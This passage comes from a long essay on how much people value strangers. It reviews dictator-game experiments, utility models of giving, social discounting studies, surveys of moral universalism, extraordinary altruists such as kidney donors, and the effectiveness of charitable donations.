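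Nearly all the students chose consistently. Only 18 of the 176 violated any of the axioms of revealed preference, and for 14 of those, a tiny change in their choices would have removed the contradiction. Economists measure how serious such violations are by how much they would have to shrink a person's budgets to make the contradictions disappear. A perfect score is 1. The waverer, who gave little when giving was cheap and a lot when it was expensive, would score 0.75. Only three students scored below 0.95.

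Simulated people who chose at random did much worse. With eight decisions, 78% of them violated the axioms, and with eleven, 95% did. But their violations can be small. *Individual Preferences for Giving* (Fisman, Kariv and Markovits, 2005) calculates that random choices on eight randomly drawn budgets score 0.91 on average, so careless choosers can easily pass a test of only eight decisions.

Fisman and colleagues ran a much harder test, giving 76 Berkeley students 50 decisions each. Only eight students never contradicted themselves, and all eight kept all the money every time. But 54 of the 76 scored above 0.90 for consistency, a level that only 12 of 25,000 random choosers reached. Most people's giving seems to follow a pattern, though imperfectly.

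The patterns differ a great deal from one person to another. Of Andreoni and Miller's students, 40 (23%) kept everything at every price. Another 25 (14%) always left both people with the same amount, and 11 (6%) always put the tokens where they were worth most. Economists often label the equalisers Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued, roughly, that a just society does as well as it can for its worst-off members. They label the total-maximisers utilitarian. (Fisman and colleagues swap the figures for these two groups when they cite them.)

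Choosing equal payoffs could reduce the total. In the decision with 40 tokens, each worth three points to the student or one to the stranger, an equaliser had to pass 30 tokens, which left each of them with $3. If she had kept all the tokens, their total would have been $12 instead of $6.

The 11 total-maximisers come closest to being utilitarians. When a token was worth the same to both people, the total was the same whoever got it, and six of the 11 kept every token. A utilitarian may break ties either way, but this suggests that several of them favoured themselves, though not enough to keep tokens that were worth more to the other person.

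The other 100 students fitted none of the three patterns exactly, so Andreoni and Miller assigned each to the nearest one. With exact and approximate cases combined, 47% were selfish, 30% were equalisers and 22% were total-maximisers.

### One formula for several kinds of giver

To describe the approximate cases, Andreoni and Miller used a single utility function:

U = [a·s^r + (1 − a)·o^r]^(1/r)

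Here *a* is the weight on the dictator's own money, so an egoist has an *a* of 1, and *r* describes how readily she will trade one person's money for the other's. If *r* is 1, she cares only about the weighted sum of the two amounts. As *r* falls, she becomes more reluctant to let either person end up with much less than the other, and as it approaches minus infinity, she cares only about whoever has less. With *a* = 0.5 and *r* = 1, the formula is the average of the two amounts, and she is a utilitarian about money.

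Suppose she has £100 and each pound for the stranger costs her *p* pounds. At her best choice, moving a little more money either way would gain her nothing, which requires that

s/o = [p · a/(1 − a)]^(1/(1 − r)).

If we write *k* for this ratio, the share of her money that she keeps is *k*/(*k* + *p*).

For the weakly selfish type, Andreoni and Miller estimated *a* at 0.758 and *r* at 0.621. When *p* is 1, the term in square brackets is 3.13 and the exponent is 2.64, so she keeps about £20 for every pound the stranger gets, or 95% of her money. At half price, the term in brackets falls to 1.57 and the ratio to about 3.3, so she keeps 87%. The same steps give the figures for the other two types, with the amount she keeps first and the amount the stranger gets second:

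| Type | *a* | *r* | £1 for the stranger costs £1 | £1 for the stranger costs 50p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly selfish | 0.758 | 0.621 | £95 / £5 | £87 / £27 |
| Weak equaliser | 0.654 | −0.350 | £62 / £38 | £66 / £69 |
| Weak total-maximiser | 0.576 | 0.669 | £72 / £28 | £38 / £123 |
| Utilitarian about money | 0.5 | 1 | any split | £0 / £200 |

The weak equaliser keeps slightly more when giving becomes cheaper, because she can help the stranger for less and spends some of the saving on herself. The weak total-maximiser looks meaner than the equaliser at full price but gives nearly twice as much at half price. An ordinary dictator game, in which giving a pound always costs a pound, would therefore be misleading about which of them is closer to a utilitarian.

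Under the formula, when both people have the same amount, an extra pound for the stranger is worth (1 − *a*)/*a* pounds of the dictator's own money. That is 32p for the weakly selfish type, 53p for the weak equaliser and 74p for the weak total-maximiser. This value rises when the dictator has more than the stranger and falls when she has less.

### Disliking inequality

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 that people care about the gap itself. For two people, their formula is

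U = s − α · max(o − s, 0) − β · max(s − o, 0),

where α measures how much a person dislikes being behind and β how much she dislikes being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, less than 1 and no greater than α, so people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead.

A dictator who starts with all the money is ahead of the stranger. If she gives £1 at full price, she loses £1 and narrows the gap by £2, so she gains only if β is above one half. In that case she keeps giving until the amounts are equal, and otherwise she gives nothing. At half price, giving the stranger £1 costs her 50p and narrows the gap by £1.50, so she gives if β is above one third. The formula accounts for the two clusters of gifts at nothing and half, but it cannot explain why someone would give a fifth.

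Nobody with these preferences is a utilitarian. Someone whose β is exactly one half values a stranger's pound as much as her own while she has more money than the stranger. But when she has less, and her α is above zero, she dislikes any further gain to the stranger, even if it costs her nothing.

Andreoni and Miller looked for this kind of envy in 34 of their students. They fixed how many points the student and a stranger would get, and let the student decide what a point was worth, from nothing to ten cents. In one decision, the student had 10 points and the stranger had 130. At ten cents a point, the student would earn $1 and the stranger $13, while at six cents they would earn $0.60 and $7.80. Eight of the 34 students chose less than ten cents at least once, mostly when the stranger stood to get more than they did. But in 88% of all decisions, students chose the full ten cents, as a utilitarian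 always would.

Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin proposed a more general formula in 2002. Leaving aside a part that deals with how people respond to each other's earlier moves, it comes to

U = (1 − w)·s + w·o, with w = ρ when she is ahead and w = σ when she is behind.

Fehr and Schmidt's formula is the case where ρ equals β and σ equals −α. Both ρ and σ are one half for a utilitarian about money and zero for an egoist. Charness and Rabin say people have "social-welfare preferences" if they give positive weight to both their own money and the stranger's, and give the stranger's at least as much weight when they are ahead as when they are behind.

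Capraro and colleagues report that in their experiments, pure self-interest explained 68% of the data, inequality aversion 75% and social-welfare preferences 97%. The 97% is good evidence that few people will harm a stranger for nothing, but little evidence about whether they maximise the total payoff. Social-welfare preferences rule out altogether only those choices in which somebody loses and nobody gains. If one person gains and the other loses, a large enough weight on the stranger's payoff will explain a generous choice, and a small enough weight will explain a selfish one.

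Dirk Engelmann and Martin Strobel compared the theories using decisions for which they predicted different choices. A mixture of selfishness, concern for the total payoff and concern for the worst off fitted people's choices best. When inequality aversion did well, it was often because it made the same prediction as concern for the worst off.

### How much weight does a stranger get?

Each student made 50 decisions, so Fisman and colleagues could fit Andreoni and Miller's formula to individual students. Twenty of the 76 students always kept everything. The researchers set aside students like these, along with the least consistent, and estimated *a* and *r* for the remaining 45. For 22 of them, *r* was between 0.1 and 0.9, so they spent a larger share of their money on giving when it was cheap. Another 14 had a clearly negative *r* and leaned towards equality. For five, *r* was close to zero,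 so they spent about the same share on the stranger whatever the price.

One student, with an estimated *a* of 0.50 and *r* of 0.99, was almost exactly a utilitarian about money. Another, with estimates of 0.51 and −0.01, chose much like the sharer and so might be a utilitarian too, depending on how money affects wellbeing. Only two of the 76 maximised the total in every decision, a smaller proportion than in Andreoni and Miller's study, perhaps because 50 decisions offer more chances to deviate.

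Fisman and colleagues conclude that more people care about raising the total than about reducing differences. That describes how the students responded to price, but a person can respond to price and still give very little. For example, the weakly selfish type in the table has an *r* of 0.621 but passes only 5% of her money at full price.

Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2019), in *The many Faces of Human Sociality*, used a statistical model to sort people into types that were not defined in advance. They found three types, all stable over time and none purely selfish. An earlier version (Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk, 2016) reports that knowing a person's type substantially improved predictions of how she would behave in other games. Adding estimates made for each individual improved the predictions little or not at all.

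A selfish type could be absent even though 23% and 26% of students never gave anything. One possible reason is that a type describes a group's typical preferences, so a mildly generous group can include some people who never give. Another is that a small weight on strangers shows up only when giving is very cheap. Someone who values a stranger's dollar at a constant 20 cents will keep everything even when giving a dollar costs 25 cents, the lowest price Andreoni and Miller offered. They acknowledge that some of their perfectly selfish students might have given at prices outside the range they tested.

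A recent preprint, *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025), puts the weight lower than most of these studies suggest. It had people choose between two fixed pairs of payoffs, each payoff a random number from 1 to 5, and compared 526 possible utility functions. Most people gave a stranger's payoff a reliably positive weight, but only about a ninth of the weight they gave their own (roughly 0.11).

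This figure probably understates how much people were willing to give up, because the function has a separate term for the dislike of being ahead. Suppose a person puts a weight of 1 on her own money and 0.11 on the stranger's, and loses 0.2 for each pound she is ahead. (The 0.2 is only for illustration, and I ignore the curvature in the fitted function.) While she is ahead, an extra pound is worth 0.8 to her if she gets it and 0.31 if the stranger does, so she would give up nearly 40p to get the stranger a pound. The reported weight therefore depends on whether discomfort about inequality counts as concern for the other person.

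Stanley and colleagues also found that people disliked being ahead more than being behind, which contradicts Fehr and Schmidt's assumption. However, participants met the same identifiable partners over several rounds, so some choices may have been responses to a partner's earlier behavior.

### Changing the setting

Formulas fitted to one experiment can predict behavior in others fairly well. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players earns more by defecting whatever the other does, though both would earn more if both cooperated. Andreoni and Miller used the preferences they had estimated to predict that between 6% and 22% of people would cooperate, and in an earlier experiment of theirs the rate had been 20%. But all the formulas so far rest on the assumption that people care only about who ends up with how much, and several experiments show that people care about other things too.

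John List gave dictators $10 and recipients $5, and let the dictators pass up to $5. About 70% passed something, and the most common gift was $2.50, which left both people with $7.50. He then ran the game again with the added option of taking $1 from the recipient. Only 20% took the dollar, but the peak at $2.50 disappeared and the most common choice was now to give nothing.

Someone who prefers $7.50 each to $10 for herself and $5 for the other person should still prefer it when given an extra option she doesn't want, but some dictators evidently did not. A natural explanation is that keeping the whole $10 looks mean when it is the least generous option, but fairly decent when the dictator could have taken money from the other person. Capraro and colleagues report that Nicholas Bardsley and, later, Alexander Cappelen and colleagues found similar results.

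Engel's analysis of all the dictator games found no significant effect of the option to take. Zhang and Ortmann repeated the analysis in *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments* and found that this result came from how Engel had coded the option. In their version, the effect was statistically significant and large enough to matter. They reproduced Engel's other findings.

Some dictators would rather not face the choice. Edward Lazear, Ulrike Malmendier and Roberto Weber found people who gave money away when they had to play, but left when they could collect the full amount without playing. Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes found that some would even pay $1 to leave. Suppose the sum is $10, and a dictator who leaves gets $9 while the stranger gets nothing and never hears about the game. An egoist should stay and keep $10, and someone who cares about the stranger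 should stay, keep $9 and give away $1. Leaving makes sense only for someone who wants to avoid being asked, or to avoid disappointing a stranger who knows about the game.

Dana, Weber and Kuang let dictators choose without finding out how their choice would affect the recipient, and dictators were less generous when they had this option. Suppose option A pays the dictator £10 and option B pays her £9, and one of the two, with equal probability, also gives the stranger £10. If she values a stranger's pound at 25p, she should choose B if she knows that B helps the stranger, because £9 plus a quarter of £10 is more than £10. Finding out is free and might lead her to a better choice. If she would choose B when she knows that B helps, but prefers not to find out and takes A, she is not maximising any weighted sum of the two payoffs.

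People also tend to give less when no one can identify them, and many think a fair split depends on who produced the money. Andreoni and Miller cite two studies with "double blind" procedures, designed so that even the experimenter could not link a gift to its giver. Average giving was 9% in one and 15% in the other, well below the usual level. Capraro and colleagues describe an experiment in which Cappelen and colleagues had participants produce the money before dividing it. Cappelen's team classed about 40% of participants as thinking equal shares were fair regardless of who had produced what. Another 43% wanted to reward effort but not talent, and 17% wanted each person to keep what he or she had produced. A utilitarian would consider who produced what, and whether through effort or talent, only where it affected how hard people would work in future.

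Even the labels on the options affect what people choose. Valerio Capraro and David Rand had people choose between giving three participants equal payoffs and giving them a larger but unequal total, which sets equality directly against the utilitarian total. The payoffs stayed the same, but more people chose the larger total when it was labelled "more generous", and more chose the equal division when it was labelled "more fair".

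Capraro and colleagues conclude that people want to do what they think is right in the situation, which depends on more than the payoffs. Their view also fits the results of a large experiment that compared eight standard measures of concern for others. The measures fell into three groups, which reflected altruism, punishment and dislike of inequality, and a person's scores in one group barely predicted her scores in the others. If everyone had a single attitude to other people's payoffs, those scores should be correlated.

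I think the generosity in dictator games is at least partly real. Four fifths of List's dictators declined to take a dollar from someone they would never meet, and an egoist would have taken it. Some may have held back because they cared about the recipient and others because they think taking is wrong. But the experiments give reason to doubt that the 20% or 30% people give measures how much a stranger matters to them, because giving is partly a response to being asked, with few options, by an experimenter who will see the answer.

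### From money to wellbeing

Even a perfectly measured weight on a stranger's money would not be a weight on the stranger's wellbeing. A pound does more good for a poor person than for a rich one, so the two weights are equal only when the two people are about equally well off. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of what a person consumes, an extra pound is worth one divided by their consumption, and therefore

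weight on the stranger's money = weight on the stranger's wellbeing × (own consumption ÷ stranger's consumption).

Two students in the same classroom probably consume similar amounts, so the fraction is close to 1 and the weights roughly agree. This is one good reason to run such experiments with students, despite the drawbacks of student samples.

It also makes the equalisers look less like utilitarians. Andreoni and Miller note that the payoffs in their experiment are changes in people's consumption, not their total consumption. Suppose two students each spend $1,000 a month. If one of them gets another $10, the value of her next dollar falls by only about 1%. So a student who gives up $3 to give a classmate $1 can't justify it by the greater good the dollar will do, unless she thinks the classmate is much poorer than she is. She might still be a utilitarian who mistakenly treats the money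 in the experiment as all the money either of them has. But if we assume that the equalisers don't make this mistake, the total-maximisers are the only group whose choices match the theory, and they made up 6% of one sample and 3% of the other.

When incomes differ, the weight a giver puts on a stranger's money can be a very misleading guide to the weight she puts on his wellbeing. Suppose the stranger lives on a fiftieth of what she does. A utilitarian would value a pound for him at £50 of her own. If she values it at £1, she may seem perfectly impartial, but her weight on his wellbeing is only 0.02. Similarly, someone who values a pound for a person twice as rich as himself at 50p may seem to favour himself, but he gives that person's wellbeing the same weight as his own.

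A weight on strangers that looks selfish in a laboratory can imply very large donations outside it. If the preprint's estimate of roughly one ninth were a weight on wellbeing that applied to every stranger, someone with this weight would value a pound for a stranger on a fiftieth of her income at about £5.60 of her own. She would keep giving until she consumed only nine times as much as he did, provided that there were always more people as poor as he was and that the money reached them. By then she would have given away 82% of what she started with.

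## Whom do people help, and do they give more where it does more good?

A utilitarian would give a stranger's wellbeing the same weight as a sister's, and would donate wherever the money did the most good. Most people do neither. They generally think it right to put family and friends first, but few would say that a donation ought to do less good than it could. Even so, people rarely check how much good their donations do, and many don't change their minds about where to give when they find out.

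### From the closest friend to the hundredth person

*Social Discounting* (Jones and Rachlin, 2006) introduced the usual test of how generosity depends on closeness. A participant imagines a list of the 100 people closest to her, with her dearest friend or relative at number 1, and then makes choices about one of them, say number 20. In a typical version, she first chooses between $85 for herself and $75 for number 20. The amount for herself then falls in steps of $10, down to $5. If she keeps the money at $75 but gives it up at $65, researchers estimate that she would forgo at most $70 for number 20. She then makes the same choices about other people on the list.

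Jones and Rachlin found that this amount falls with distance along a hyperbola:

v = V/(1 + kN)

Here *v* is the most she would forgo for person number *N*, *V* is the most she would forgo for someone at no distance, and *k* measures how steeply her generosity falls with distance. Suppose, for illustration, that *V* is $85 and *k* is 0.05. For a good friend at number 5, 1 + *kN* is 1.25, so she would give up $68 to get him $75. For the person at number 100, 1 + *kN* is 6, so she would give up about $14. Her weight on the friend's money is 68/75, or 0.91, and her weight on the hundredth person's is 0.19. The person at number 1 gets a weight of 1.08, slightly more than she gives herself.

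A hyperbola falls quickly at first and then flattens out. In this example, the amount drops by $24 between the first person and the tenth, but by only $10 between the fiftieth and the hundredth. An exponential curve loses the same proportion at every step, so one that matched the hyperbola at the first and tenth person would fall to only $1.60 by the hundredth. According to *Quantitative Cross-Cultural Similarities and Differences in Social Discounting for Gains and Losses*, Jones and Rachlin tried both curves and the hyperbola fitted better. People's concern seems to drop sharply at the edge of their inner circle and change much less beyond it.

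However, the list leaves out most of humanity. In some versions the hundredth person is a nameless stranger, but in others she is someone the participant might recognise and run into. Extending the curve beyond the list gives implausible results. For the millionth-closest person it gives a sixth of a cent, but people who donate to foreign charities clearly value the recipients more than that.

Much of this research uses hypothetical money, which may matter less than expected. *Real and hypothetical rewards in self-control and social discounting* found no significant difference between discount rates for real and hypothetical rewards.

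A more serious doubt is whether the results hold for people other than Americans and university students. In *Generalizability is not optional*, Tiokhin, Hackman and colleagues (2019) reviewed 43 groups of participants and found that 40 were from the United States, university students, or both. They then adapted the task for 200 villagers in Bangladesh and 44 in Indonesia, many of whom could read little, and gave it to 40 American students for comparison. Participants named the 20 people outside their household they felt closest to, then chose between keeping something worth up to a day's wage and giving it to one of these people. The experimenters paid out one choice, and in Bangladesh they used rice instead of money.

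The Americans gave much less to people they were less close to, while the Bangladeshi villagers gave up little for anyone and the Indonesian villagers gave up a good deal for close and less close people alike. In all three places, participants tended to give less to people better off than themselves than to people worse off, as a utilitarian would.

Most of the villagers who gave anything switched back and forth between keeping and giving, so they may not have understood the task. But the team had run comprehension checks, and the inconsistent villagers were no more or less generous than the consistent ones. A larger limitation is that nobody's list included members of their own household, and the villagers may well have put their children far ahead of everyone else. The study shows only that the smooth decline in generosity from one acquaintance to the next is not universal.

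Cultures may differ mainly in how they treat family. *Cross-cultural study of kinship premium and social discounting of generosity* compared how much French and Chinese students gave to real recipients. The Chinese students gave more to close family, but the two groups' giving to other people did not differ significantly at any social distance.

People also seem to be more selfish with money than with pain. *Social discounting of pain* cites several experiments in which participants endured pain to spare an anonymous person whom they would never meet again. If they had discounted strangers' pain as people discount strangers' money, they would have let the stranger suffer instead. Some paid more to relieve another participant's pain than to relieve similar pain of their own. Taken literally, this means they gave a stranger a weight above 1, which is more than utilitarianism requires. They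 are unlikely to have valued the stranger's whole life above their own, and more likely were unwilling to be the one who let somebody else get hurt.

### Dividing money between other people

Someone who keeps $60 instead of giving it to the fiftieth person on her list may be favouring herself over other people in general, or close people over distant ones. In *Universalism*, Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025) tried to measure only the second preference. Between September 2020 and February 2021, interviewers surveyed nationally representative samples totalling about 64,000 people in 60 countries. Respondents imagined dividing all of $1,000, or a comparable sum in local money, between two people with the same standard of living. One was a random stranger from their own country. The other was a family member, a friend, a neighbour, or someone who shared their religion or their ethnic background.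 Interviewers asked each respondent about two of these five, chosen at random. Another question compared a stranger from the respondent's own country with a stranger from anywhere in the world.

About 26% of respondents divided the money equally every time, and 17% gave the more distant person 20% or less across the different situations. The stranger's average share ranged from about 26% in China, India and Israel to 46% in Ethiopia. People favoured relatives much more than they favoured those who shared only their religion or ethnicity. They also clearly favoured compatriots over foreigners.

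The answers seem to reflect something real, since people who gave strangers more were also more likely to say they had recently helped one. In the sample as a whole, these people were also more inclined to support redistribution, immigration and a focus on the global rather than the local poor. But in low- and middle-income countries, the answers explained very little of people's political views.

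Cappelen and colleagues found that division was slightly less equal in countries with higher average incomes, although many psychologists had expected rich Western countries to be the most impartial. Strangers got more in democracies and less in countries with a history of tight kinship networks or of irrigated farming, which requires neighbours to cooperate closely. Experience of democracy also went with more equal division in comparisons between age groups within a country and between migrants from different countries. These findings don't prove what causes impartiality, but the differences are large enough to make it unlikely that people everywhere are partial to a fixed degree.

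If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption, as assumed earlier, the average split of $740 to the friend and $260 to the stranger is best only for someone who weights the two almost equally. Suppose both people already spend $30,000 a year. After the gifts, the friend has $30,740 and the stranger $30,260, so the giver's weight on the stranger must be 30,260/30,740, or 0.98, of her weight on the friend, rather than the roughly one third suggested by the ratio of the gifts. Anyone whose relative weight was below 0.97 would maximise the weighted total by giving the friend the whole $1,000. Few people who split the money 74 to 26 can have been maximising such a total. They were probably compromising between loyalty and fairness.

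The survey also leaves out the main reason a utilitarian has for sending money abroad, which is that many foreigners are much poorer. In *How to properly measure moral universalism*, Boyer-Kassem and Duchene object to similar questions in an earlier American survey, which told respondents to imagine that the foreigner earns as much as an average American. Respondents who follow this instruction may hardly think of people in countries like Uganda. Those who ignore it may give the American more because they expect the same sum to buy less in America, which would make them look more partial than they are. But the equal split may also make people look more impartial than they are. It costs respondents nothing, since they cannot keep any of the money, and someone who had not thought about the question might choose it too.

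Other measures of impartiality also have the problem that they rely on answers that require no sacrifice. *People Who Identify with All of Humanity Make Less of a Moral Distinction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in China, where the sociologist Fei described social ties as ripples spreading from a stone thrown into a lake. In the first study, 301 people answered questions such as how close they felt to people anywhere in the world. They then placed each of 18 kinds of people in one of four circles of moral concern, from an inner circle of those they owed the most to those outside the moral boundary. The researchers measured how sharply each participant distinguished between close and distant people by the difference between the participant's average concern for the inner circle and for people at the fringes.

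This gap was smaller among people who identified more strongly with humanity (r = −.37). It had a correlation of −.89 with concern for people at the fringes but only .19 with concern for the inner circle, so a narrow gap mostly reflected more concern for outsiders rather than less concern for family. In a later experiment, Zhao and colleagues prompted some participants to identify with humanity, which reduced the gap, partly by increasing their support for impartial beneficence.

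However, a questionnaire doesn't limit how much concern people can express. A respondent can put both refugees and her mother in her inner circle, but she can't give the same $1,000 to both.

### People who gave a kidney to a stranger

Some people have made the large sacrifice of giving a kidney to a stranger. *Choosing Not to Eat Meat* cites estimates of about 4,000 such living donors in the United States between 2001 and 2022, and more than 1,000 in the United Kingdom. The American figure is about 180 a year in a country of more than 300 million people.

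Vekaria and colleagues (2017) tested whether such donors feel closer to strangers or simply value them more. According to Kalenscher's commentary, *Love thy stranger* (2017), they compared 21 donors with 39 similar people who had not donated. Participants placed figures on a screen to show how close they felt to others, such as relatives, friends and neighbours. The two groups placed the figures almost identically, but the donors' generosity hardly fell with distance. They valued money for a complete stranger about as much as the non-donors valued money for a good acquaintance. Kalenscher also points out that the money was imaginary and that the donors presumably knew why the researchers were studying them, so they may have answered as people expect an altruist to answer.

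Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues (2023), in *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations of real-world extraordinary altruists*, tested a wider range of people, including liver and bone marrow donors, aid workers, and people who had won medals for risking their lives in rescues. They gave the discounting task to 217 altruists and 58 other people. On average, all six groups discounted less than the comparison group, though the difference was not statistically significant for rescuers or marrow donors. People who had given a kidney to a stranger had an estimated *k* only about a quarter as large as the comparison group's. If the typical *k* were 0.05 and *V* were $85, as in the earlier illustration, the amounts people would forgo to give someone $75 would be:

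| Place on the list | Typical person (*k* = 0.05) | Kidney donor (*k* = 0.013) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $81 | $84 |
| 10 | $57 | $75 |
| 50 | $24 | $51 |
| 100 | $14 | $37 |

Even on these figures, the donor values money for the hundredth person only about half as much as money for herself. She is much closer to a utilitarian than most people, but she still favours herself over someone she barely knows.

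Discounting of this kind does not show whether a donor would also treat strangers and friends equally. Amormino, Kagel and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Close relationship partners of impartial altruists do not report diminished relationship quality*. They asked 59 donors and 71 other people to divide money between closer and more distant people they had named. For example, a participant could give $145 to the person closest to her, or have that person split $150 equally with number 50 on her list. Splitting the money would cost the closest person $70 and give the other $75. Participants knew that the researchers would pay out 10% of the amounts in one randomly selected choice. In 26 of 28 pairings of closer and more distant people, the donors gave significantly more to the more distant one.

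These choices seem to have depended more on people's attitudes to money than on any principle. Donors who were more generous with their own money were also more willing to share their closest friend's. Once the researchers took this into account, agreement with impartial beneficence on the Oxford scale did not further predict donors' choices. That may partly be because donors tend to agree with impartial beneficence, so their scores vary less. Donors give varied reasons for donating, including religious faith and explicitly utilitarian arguments. *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists* found that they value loyalty to their own group no less than other people do.

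All the groups of altruists took these tests after their sacrifice, so donating a kidney may have made some of them more generous, or at least more anxious to appear generous. I still trust the donors' results more than those of most questionnaires, because the donors did not give a kidney to please an experimenter.

### Why people approve of partiality

Experiments by Everett, McManus, Law and their respective colleagues, published between 2018 and 2022, suggest that people don't see favouring their friends as a weakness, in the way that a smoker who wants to stop sees smoking. If they did, they would regret their partiality and admire anyone who managed to be impartial.

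Amormino and colleagues summarise research in which people regard impartial helping, in the abstract, as the most praiseworthy kind. But people judge someone who fails to help a relative more harshly than someone who fails to help a stranger, and when they can't help both, most think it more appropriate to help the closer person. They also see someone who helps distant people instead of close ones who need it less as less warm, moral and trustworthy, and would rather not have her as a friend. Only relatively impartial people did not rate her lower as a friend.

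These judgements fit together if people think they have duties to family but not to strangers. Helping a stranger then earns more praise because it is optional, and neglecting a brother earns more blame because helping him is a duty. The pattern is harder for a utilitarian to explain. Helping a needier stranger presumably does more good, yet people think worse of someone who helps her instead of a relative. A two-level utilitarian like Hare could reply that valuing loyal friends is useful, and that people are judging character rather than the act. But most people who praise loyalty have never considered whether it maximises wellbeing.

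The disapproval may be one reason why impartial people are rare. If so, kidney donors should have worse relationships, but Amormino and colleagues found no clear sign of that. The donors' closest friends and relatives rated the relationship only slightly lower than other people's did, and the data were about three to four times as likely if there was no real difference as if there was one. This evidence is fairly weak, and the study would have missed donors who had fallen out with everyone, because each participant had to bring somebody along. The donors' friends were unusually generous to distant people, so someone who treats strangers and friends alike may keep her friends by choosing ones who approve.

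Caviola and Greene note that people favour their own group even when experimenters sort them by something as trivial as which colours they prefer. This favouritism develops early in childhood, and other primates show it too. People also feel less empathy for future generations than for people alive now, and they rank humans above animals even when the animals have equal or greater mental capacities. Young children rank humans above animals less than adults do, so some of that preference must be learned.

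### How much people give, and to what

A utilitarian who had decided how much to spend on strangers would want to know which strangers she could help most with the money. Ordinary donors show little sign of considering this when they give.

Kahane and colleagues reported in 2017 that the median amount given to charity in the United Kingdom was £168 a year, about 0.6% of the median salary of around £27,000. Many effective altruists, who use evidence to try to find out how to do the most good, pledge to give 10%. On the median salary that would be £2,700, or 16 times as much. The four most popular causes were children, medical research, animals and hospices. None of them focused on the developing world, where Kahane and colleagues think money arguably does the most good.

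These figures are old, and they leave out some of what people do for others, such as volunteering or sending money to relatives abroad. A donor's choice of charity can matter far more than the amount she gives. Suppose one charity does 100 times as much good per pound as another. Moving a £168 donation from the worse charity to the better one would do as much extra good as giving another £16,632 to the worse one.

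### Numbers and faces

A utilitarian's concern rises in proportion to the number of people affected. If saving 10 lives is worth a certain sacrifice, then saving 1,000 equally good lives is worth 100 times as much. Caviola and Greene report that saving 1,000 lives feels about as good as saving 10. Psychologists call this scope insensitivity. In the best-known example, people said how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. Those told about a small number of birds offered about as much as those told about a vastly larger number.

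Limited budgets explain part of this, since a household willing to pay $80 for a small number of birds may not have $8,000 for 100 times as many. But they would explain only why the amount rose less than proportionally, not why it hardly rose. Respondents may also have treated the question as a request to support bird conservation in general, and named the amount they usually give to a good cause. That would make their answers more reasonable but hardly more utilitarian, because the amount would depend on the kind of cause rather than on how much good the money does.

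Evidence is mixed on whether donors give more to a single identifiable victim than to many statistical ones. Caviola and Greene say that one identifiable victim can sometimes trigger stronger emotions than 100 statistical ones, which could happen if feeling doesn't grow with the number of victims. In a much-cited experiment, appeals about one named child in need raised more money than appeals that gave statistics about millions, but the effect did not appear in a later and larger attempt to repeat the experiment. A particular face may still help in some appeals, but it is not safe to assume that it generally does. Nor is it safe to treat the effect as a main reason why people give inefficiently, and scope insensitivity does not depend on it.

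People also dislike choosing between those who need help. Sometimes a rescuer can save three people only by leaving two others to die. Caviola and Greene report that people tend to find setting priorities this way cold or even unfair, because they treat human life as sacred and refuse to trade one life against another. Donors can avoid the choice by dividing their money among several causes. If one of two charities does 100 times as much good per pound as the other, a donor who splits £100 equally between them does only about half the good she would have done by giving it all to the better one. The split feels fairer than it is because she doesn't see the people who lose out.

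Splitting money among several charities can make sense for a very large donor, because a single charity may run out of good uses for it. A £100 donation is almost never large enough for this to matter.

### Caring about the good, or about doing it

In 1989 and 1990, the economist James Andreoni proposed that people give partly for the "warm glow", the satisfaction they get from giving itself, which may explain why donors pay so little attention to results. A donor with income *w* spends *x* on herself and gives *g*, so that *w* = *x* + *g*. If *H* is what everyone else gives, including the government, the charity receives *G* = *g* + *H*. A pure altruist, in Andreoni's sense, cares only about *x* and *G*. Someone who gives purely for the warm glow cares only about *x* and *g*. An impure altruist cares about all three.

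These types react differently when the government takes over some of the giving. Suppose a pure altruist has £100, others give £40, and she maximises

log *x* + log *G*.

At the best point *x* and *G* are equal, so she gives £30, which leaves £70 for herself and £70 for the charity. The government now taxes her £10 and gives it to the same charity. She has £90 and the charity gets £50 from other sources, so she cuts her gift to £20, and both totals return to £70. Economists call this complete crowding out. It doesn't depend on the logarithms, because she can still reach the same outcome by giving £10 less. If she cares only about outcomes, she will choose it again, since it was the best one available.

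Another donor gives 30% of her after-tax income because she enjoys giving. After the tax she gives £27 instead of £30. The charity ends up with £77, and the government's £10 has crowded out only £3 of her gift.

Economists including Kingma (1989) and Khanna and colleagues (1995) looked for complete crowding out and reported that government grants do not replace private donations pound for pound. This is evidence that many donors care about their own part in a good result as well as the result itself. It isn't conclusive, because donors may not notice a grant, or may take it as a sign that the charity is a good one. Andreoni admitted that adding a warm glow to the model was an ad hoc fix, meant as a placeholder for a better account of people's motives.

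Brain imaging does not settle the matter either. A review of 36 studies found that networks associated with reward are active when people choose to give, but a pure altruist would presumably also be pleased to see someone helped. It is also unclear how much of the warm glow is pleasure and how much is relief from guilt. Guilt could explain why some dictators paid to leave the game.

Utilitarians count the donor's pleasure in giving as part of total wellbeing, though it is usually tiny compared with the benefit to the recipient. But giving feels much the same whether it cures one person or fifty, so someone who gives for that feeling has little reason to compare charities and may even prefer five small gifts to one large one. We would expect such a donor to show scope insensitivity.

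### Ignorance or indifference?

A donor who supports a weak charity may not know that a better one exists, or she may know and not mind. Her donations alone don't show which is true. To find out, researchers have to tell her about the better charity and see whether she changes her mind.

Caviola and Greene say that few people realise that one way of helping can do a hundred or more times as much good as another, and few donors try to find out which charities are best. This is not surprising, because a donor, unlike someone who buys a bad kettle, may never learn what became of her money.

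Even a well-informed donor has to reason carefully, and according to Caviola and Greene, most people struggle with the kinds of ideas involved. Suppose one project will certainly save 5 lives, while another has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The second saves 10 lives on average, so a utilitarian who cares about expected wellbeing would choose it, although it will probably save no one. The donor also has to ask what an *extra* pound will do, because a charity with an excellent record may already have all the money it can use.

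But information is not enough, since they also report that most donors prefer a charity that appeals to their emotions even when they know their money would do more good elsewhere. People consider this acceptable, or even praiseworthy, and seem to reason that someone who does not have to give anything may give however she pleases.

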